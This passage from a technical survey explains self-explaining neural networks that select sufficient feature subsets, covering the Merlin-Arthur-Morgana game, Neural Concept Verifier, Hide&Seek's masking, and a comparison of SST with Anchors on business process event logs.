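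Suppose pictures of boats and islands all contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur then has to stop trusting sea and sky, and Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a theorem for two classes. Suppose the best possible Arthur, facing the best possible Morgana, fails on a share ε of the images, either because Merlin's part doesn't lead to the right class or because Morgana's leads to the wrong one. Then Merlin's parts determine the class completely on some set containing at least 1 − ε of the data.

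The restriction to this set matters. For example, one class might have six pictures of a different fish each and one picture of six fruits, while another has six pictures of one of those fruits each and one picture of all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. But each fish appears once in each class, so over all 14 pictures its presence gives no information about the class. A bound for the whole dataset needs an extra term for this kind of imbalance, and that term is hard to calculate for complex data. The experiments cover only two small datasets.

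*Neural Concept Verifier (2025)* applies the same game to concepts instead of pixels. It first converts the input into concepts. A selector then picks a few of them, and Arthur classifies the input using only those.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) instead makes masked features harder to recognise. Its example is a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. If a jointly trained selector sets the temperature to 0 on every warm day, 0 comes to mean "warm", even though the temperature doesn't count as a selected feature. *Hide&Seek* replaces hidden values with values drawn at random from the data, so the predicting network could detect a replacement only from a mismatch with the other features. Ellinson and colleagues found no signalling in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

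*Hide&Seek* also avoids a hard threshold, which is difficult to train with because a small change in a feature's value usually leaves the subset the same. It blends each feature x with a random replacement x̂ to give z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂, where the network chooses a weight m between 0 and 1 for each feature. The penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows during training, so the network learns to predict before the penalty pushes it to use fewer features. As in gradient search, the weights still have to be rounded to give a subset.

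### An application to business records

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) applies SST to a network that predicts the next step in a company's records, such as what will happen next to a loan application. The comparison with Anchors covers the first 200 test cases of four event logs. A subset counts as sufficient if it passes a test with uniformly random values, and an Anchors search that runs longer than ten minutes counts as a failure. These are the results with a weak size penalty:

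| Event log | Accuracy, ordinary → SST | Sufficient, Anchors | Sufficient, SST | Features, Anchors | Features, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 66.9% → 73.0% | 15.7% | 73.7% | 31 | 23 |
| Loan applications | 77.9% → 77.1% | 4.2% | 63.5% | 79 | 103 |
| IT incidents | 69.2% → 68.9% | 2.2% | 60.6% | 127 | 164 |
| Loan offers | 75.5% → 71.4% | 8.8% | 80.8% | 14 | 8 |

SST took less than a hundredth of a second per explanation, while Anchors averaged between 18 and 291 seconds. On the IT incidents, much of the gap is due to Anchors not finishing in time. It finished in only 4.3% of cases, and about half of the subsets it returned were sufficient. On the help-desk log it nearly always finished, but most of its subsets were not sufficient. With stronger size penalties allowed, SST's share of sufficient subsets on that log fell to 41.4%, while its accuracy rose to 79.9%.

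Users also see smaller explanations than the ones tested. The network needs inputs of equal length, so the program pads short cases with empty events. In the loan-application log, the average case has 7.5 events and the longest has 74, so most of a typical input is padding. The program removes any features of these empty events from an explanation before displaying it, although the sufficiency test held them fixed. The displayed subset may therefore be insufficient even when the full one passed.
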